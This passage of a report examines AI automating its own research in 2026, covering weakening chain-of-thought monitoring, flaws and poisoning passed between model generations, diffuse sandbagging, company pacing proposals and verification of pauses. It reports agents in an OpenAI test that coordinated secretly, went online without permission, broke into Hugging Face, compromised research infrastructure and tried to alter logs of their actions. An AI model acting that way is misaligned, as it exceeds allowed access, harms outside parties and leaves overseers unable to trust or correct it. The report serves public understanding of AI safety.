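AI can speed up testing too, so the problem is worst where a defence depends on a slow step. Chan and colleagues think attack and defence could keep pace with each other in computer security, which is largely digital. In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but people would still have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one patient at a time, while a virus spreads by itself.

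### More work than people can follow

Human review was already a bottleneck at Anthropic in mid-2026, and hiring more reviewers might not be enough. Chan and colleagues argue that as people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice faults and may lose the expertise to recognise them. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a similar warning to investors from Anthropic's stock market filing, in which the company says it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude speeds up its work.

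Companies use AI to monitor AI. OpenAI's main method is to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Training rewards or penalizes only the result, so the model has no direct incentive to keep a bad plan out of its reasoning. But Pachocki explains in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, many of which developers have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do much more without writing out any reasoning. Pachocki expects doubts about monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress.

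In July 2026, OpenAI's oversight of roughly 1,200 AI agents failed badly. The company had given them cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another, but they coordinated on a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure, which automated research would depend on, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

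### Flaws that pass to the next model

A model that does AI research may write training data, build practice tasks and grade other models' answers. If its grader has a blind spot, the next model can learn to exploit it and may then build the next grader, all without anyone intending it. Chan and colleagues also warn that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers didn't want, could "poison" the development of its successors.

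Whether flaws die out over successive AI models depends partly on how many of them reviewers catch. Suppose each flaw in one model would cause two in the next without review. If reviewers catch 60% of the new flaws, 0.8 remain for each flaw in the previous model, and after five generations the total has fallen to a third. If they catch only 40%, 1.2 remain, and after five generations the total is two and a half times what it was. Nobody has measured the real rates, but a modest decline in the quality of review could be enough to make the number of flaws grow instead of shrink.

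Anthropic thinks automated AI research could either improve safety or undermine it. Models might be aligned and capable enough to find safety methods that people have missed. Or today's rare misbehaviour could become more frequent and less understood with each generation of models, until people lose control. Anthropic adds that people may be unable to build the tools needed to tell which is happening.

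Even a well-behaved model could build a badly behaved one. Pachocki describes weaknesses in two common ways to train good behaviour. Rewarding good behaviour directly usually works well, but the model may behave differently in situations that training didn't cover. Training on carefully chosen text can give a model good habits, but if developers then train it hard enough on very difficult goals, it may learn to compromise its principles to reach them.

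### A wider gap between internal and public models

Companies generally use new models internally before releasing them. If a company waits three months to release a model and the pace of progress doubles, its staff are ahead of the public by what used to be six months of progress. At ten times the old pace, the same wait would put them ahead by what used to be two and a half years of progress.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, warns that such a gap could concentrate economic power in one company, or give it an advantage in hacking or persuasion. Chan and colleagues apply the argument to governments. They argue that checks on power work only while nobody can far outthink everyone else, and that a state might be able to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. Rivals who expected this might attack first. Both groups call these risks uncertain, and rivals may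 copy new capabilities quickly enough to prevent them.

### Agents as safety researchers

OpenAI makes the hopeful argument that an automated AI researcher can also do safety research. Agents have already beaten two human researchers at training a strong model with a weak teacher, though the agents' method didn't work on a production model.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives another example. The company pays "bug bounties" to outsiders who find jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). It set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all those outsiders combined, and tested an automated system against bounties for its biological weapons filters. It announced that it had met the goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

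AI agents are well suited to finding jailbreaks because it is easy to check whether an attack gets past a filter. It is much harder to check whether a new training method has given a model good values, since the model may behave well only in the situations people thought to test. Agents could therefore produce hundreds of promising training methods that nobody can evaluate.

The agents also have to be trustworthy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses "diffuse sandbagging", in which models quietly do worse work than they could across many tasks. Anthropic thinks its safeguards would probably prevent this from causing a catastrophe. But sandbagging would be especially damaging in safety research, because people would rely on the results to decide whether to trust the next model.

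Finally, companies would have to give safety research enough chips and let its results determine how fast other research goes. OpenAI says it can't assume safety will keep pace with capabilities. Pachocki notes that concrete advances in safety so far have been closely tied to general AI progress. Training on human feedback made early assistants more useful as well as safer, and developers could monitor chains of thought only once models reasoned in words. This link is a reason to keep doing AI research, but it also makes it difficult to speed up safety alone.

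### What happened when OpenAI paused training

On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it secured its research environments and extended its monitoring. Other research continued, some of it under tighter controls.

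OpenAI imposed a second restriction on 7 August, when early evidence suggested that its new model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. The restriction allowed Astra to run only in more secure environments. Over the following week, computing use fell by 59.2% for Astra-class models and rose by 17.2% for other models, which offset about 85% of the fall.

These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing in question and the total fell by only about 2%. The restriction therefore moved research to other models without reducing it much. OpenAI concludes that plans to slow AI down should also cover what happens to the computing power they free up.

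The data cover one week and one type of training, and they don't measure the value of the replacement experiments. If those experiments were researchers' second-best ideas, the restriction may have slowed progress more than the chip counts suggest. The restriction also achieved its immediate purpose of moving a potentially dangerous model into a safer place.

### Company leaders call for a slowdown

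In an essay published on 6 September, the same day as OpenAI's figures, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed for much longer. He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. He wanted governments, outside auditors or international bodies to eventually make such standards compulsory.

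The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier. Pachocki also says that OpenAI is directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. This is compatible with his view that no lab should scale at maximum speed if one company can't change the pace by stopping alone, but every company can use that reasoning to justify continuing.

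A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive made a similar appeal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that investing in safety was no longer enough and that capabilities had to improve more slowly so that safety could keep up. The heads of some other large AI companies added their support, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had already signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research.

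### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets a threshold for when AI research has become fast enough to require extra precautions. The current version dates from July 2026. According to Zinner, one of two ways to meet the threshold is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says its newest model isn't close to doing this.

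The other is to observe or expect a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have at the baseline. An increase in researchers' productivity alone doesn't count. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to produce even greater acceleration.

Anthropic's public position changed in just over two weeks. On 26 October, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened, and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

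Cotra had already concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had crossed the policy's threshold. METR had found that the pace had about doubled and that AI was probably sustaining it, and Cotra matched these findings to the policy's two main conditions. The first condition depends on whether the pace has doubled, and METR's uncertainty ranged from well below a doubling to well above it. The second is fairly easy to satisfy, because AI's contribution only has to be plausible.

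The date of the crossing is even less certain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from its models was low at the time. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed it.

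Counting expectations can give Anthropic earlier warning than benchmarks, which measure models that already exist and so show a doubling only months after the research behind it was done. But outsiders can't check the forecasts behind the announcement, because Anthropic hasn't said which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects, and it redacted forecasts from METR's report.

Meeting the threshold leads to more monitoring at Anthropic but does not automatically trigger a pause. The company plans to record all critical AI development and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. It also plans more security research and systematic tests of its models' alignment. Its policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

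### A waiting period between models

At the end of November, Amodei proposed a more direct way to slow AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and rules on the overall pace of AI.

Anthropic adopted a small version of the speed limit as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is also delaying pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

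Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that Claude might reach a very dangerous level of capability in only six more generations. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months.

A fixed wait matters more as the research loop gets faster. A 14-day wait lengthens a three-month generation by about 16%, but doubles a two-week one. The actual delay would usually be smaller, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. The rule would therefore do little to slow today's research, though it might prevent an extremely rapid series of models, each building the next, before anyone has tested them.

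### Agreed limits on capability

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses the proposal alongside Amodei's in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

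Any such limit needs a measure of capability. Pachocki suggested perplexity, the measure behind OpenAI's record of pretraining loss. Its advantage is that it is a single number companies can track during training.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December by publishing his company's figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. A limit on it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, whose gains hardly show up in perplexity. In August, OpenAI's researchers quickly found other uses for chips they could no longer use for Astra, which supports this objection. A workable limit would probably need several measures, including tests of the finished model.

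### What a joint pause would need

Anthropic says it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. It expects it would pause if reliable checks existed and other developers at or near the frontier paused too. Several well-resourced companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

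Verification is the hardest part of an agreement to pause AI research. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and the chips it uses have many other purposes. Each company would have a strong incentive to cheat, because whoever continued in secret could take the lead. Governments have verified arms control treaties, such as the one on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but they took decades to build the necessary equipment and trust.

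According to OpenAI's figures, an inspector who measured only total computing in August would have seen almost no change when the company restricted Astra. Verifying limits on automated research would therefore require some knowledge of what the chips were doing, without exposing trade secrets. IFP recommends that government and industry jointly develop the technology for this and build a data centre whose activity outsiders can fully verify. Chan and colleagues suggest working with data centre operators on ways to pause particular kinds of AI research without interrupting customers' services.

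### What companies could disclose

Governments can't decide when to act if only the companies know how much research AI is doing. Part of AISI's primer covers the evidence that would help governments and the public keep track, and the actions developers could take. More broadly, AISI wants developers to agree on good technical practice. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AISI, 2026) says that recent progress has outpaced several ways of managing risk, and that risks now emerge during development itself. The institute hopes that agreed practices could later inform formal standards, but it isn't trying to impose requirements.

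Chan and colleagues would go further and have governments consider compulsory reporting. They want data on three matters:

- *The chance of an explosion:* how companies divide spending between staff, experiments and AI labour, and how much compute, data or slow experiments hold them back.
- *Its beginning:* what share of research contributions comes from AI, and how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient.
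- *Human control:* where companies use AI in important research decisions, how they oversee it, and what incidents have occurred.

A related paper, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), proposes 14 measures in four categories.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Experiments | How well oversight systems catch bad behaviour in controlled tests |
| Staff surveys | How much more productive researchers think AI makes them |
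| Daily operations | How researchers divide their time |
| Organisation | The share of research spending that goes to capital |

Measurements of how well oversight works would be especially useful, because the figures companies publish mostly describe speed. If a company reported that AI does 90% of its research, readers still wouldn't know whether the company's monitors catch 99% of serious misbehaviour or 50%.

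OpenAI supports a legal requirement to publicly track progress towards recursive self-improvement. Deciding what to publish could still be difficult, because the most informative data may also help competitors. Anthropic made its redactions for this reason. Giving outside evaluators full access would partly solve the problem. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators inside the company, but when evaluators can't publish the evidence, the public has to trust their judgement.

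### The case against slowing down

Amodei favours slowing AI development but rejects stopping it entirely as "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that a careful company can build it safely. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts the claim about a careful company without arguing for it.

The argument from competition is strongest against a company pausing alone, and weaker against a pause that competitors join and can verify. Anthropic says a lone pause would change which company is in front without giving the world a way to decide what to do next. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that models anyone can download are about four months behind the best private ones, so a long pause by the leaders could erase their lead.

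Slowing down also means lost benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and IFP points to new medicines and faster economic growth. A few months can matter enormously to a patient, but a three-month pause would normally delay a new drug by no more than three months, and by less if the drug would have had to wait for a clinical trial anyway.

Governments could also misuse the power to slow research. Chan and colleagues give the example of rules that hold back every company except a favoured one. IFP calls "pacing" a vague term and warns that public alarm could lead to crude measures such as a ban on new data centres, which would stop useful work along with dangerous work. IFP would prefer thresholds, set in advance, for the riskiest automated research. Companies that crossed one would have incentives to move chips and staff to safety research or to products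 that use existing AI. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today.

Pachocki considers defence the best reason to keep training much smarter models quickly, because people may need powerful, aligned AI to secure computer systems, stop rogue agents and invent new protections. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this circular, because the proposed answer to dangerous AI is to build more powerful AI. The argument is only partly circular, since a developer that stops can't prevent others from building dangerous systems. But some defensive work, such as fixing the thousands of software flaws that Mythos Preview has already found, doesn't depend on a smarter model.
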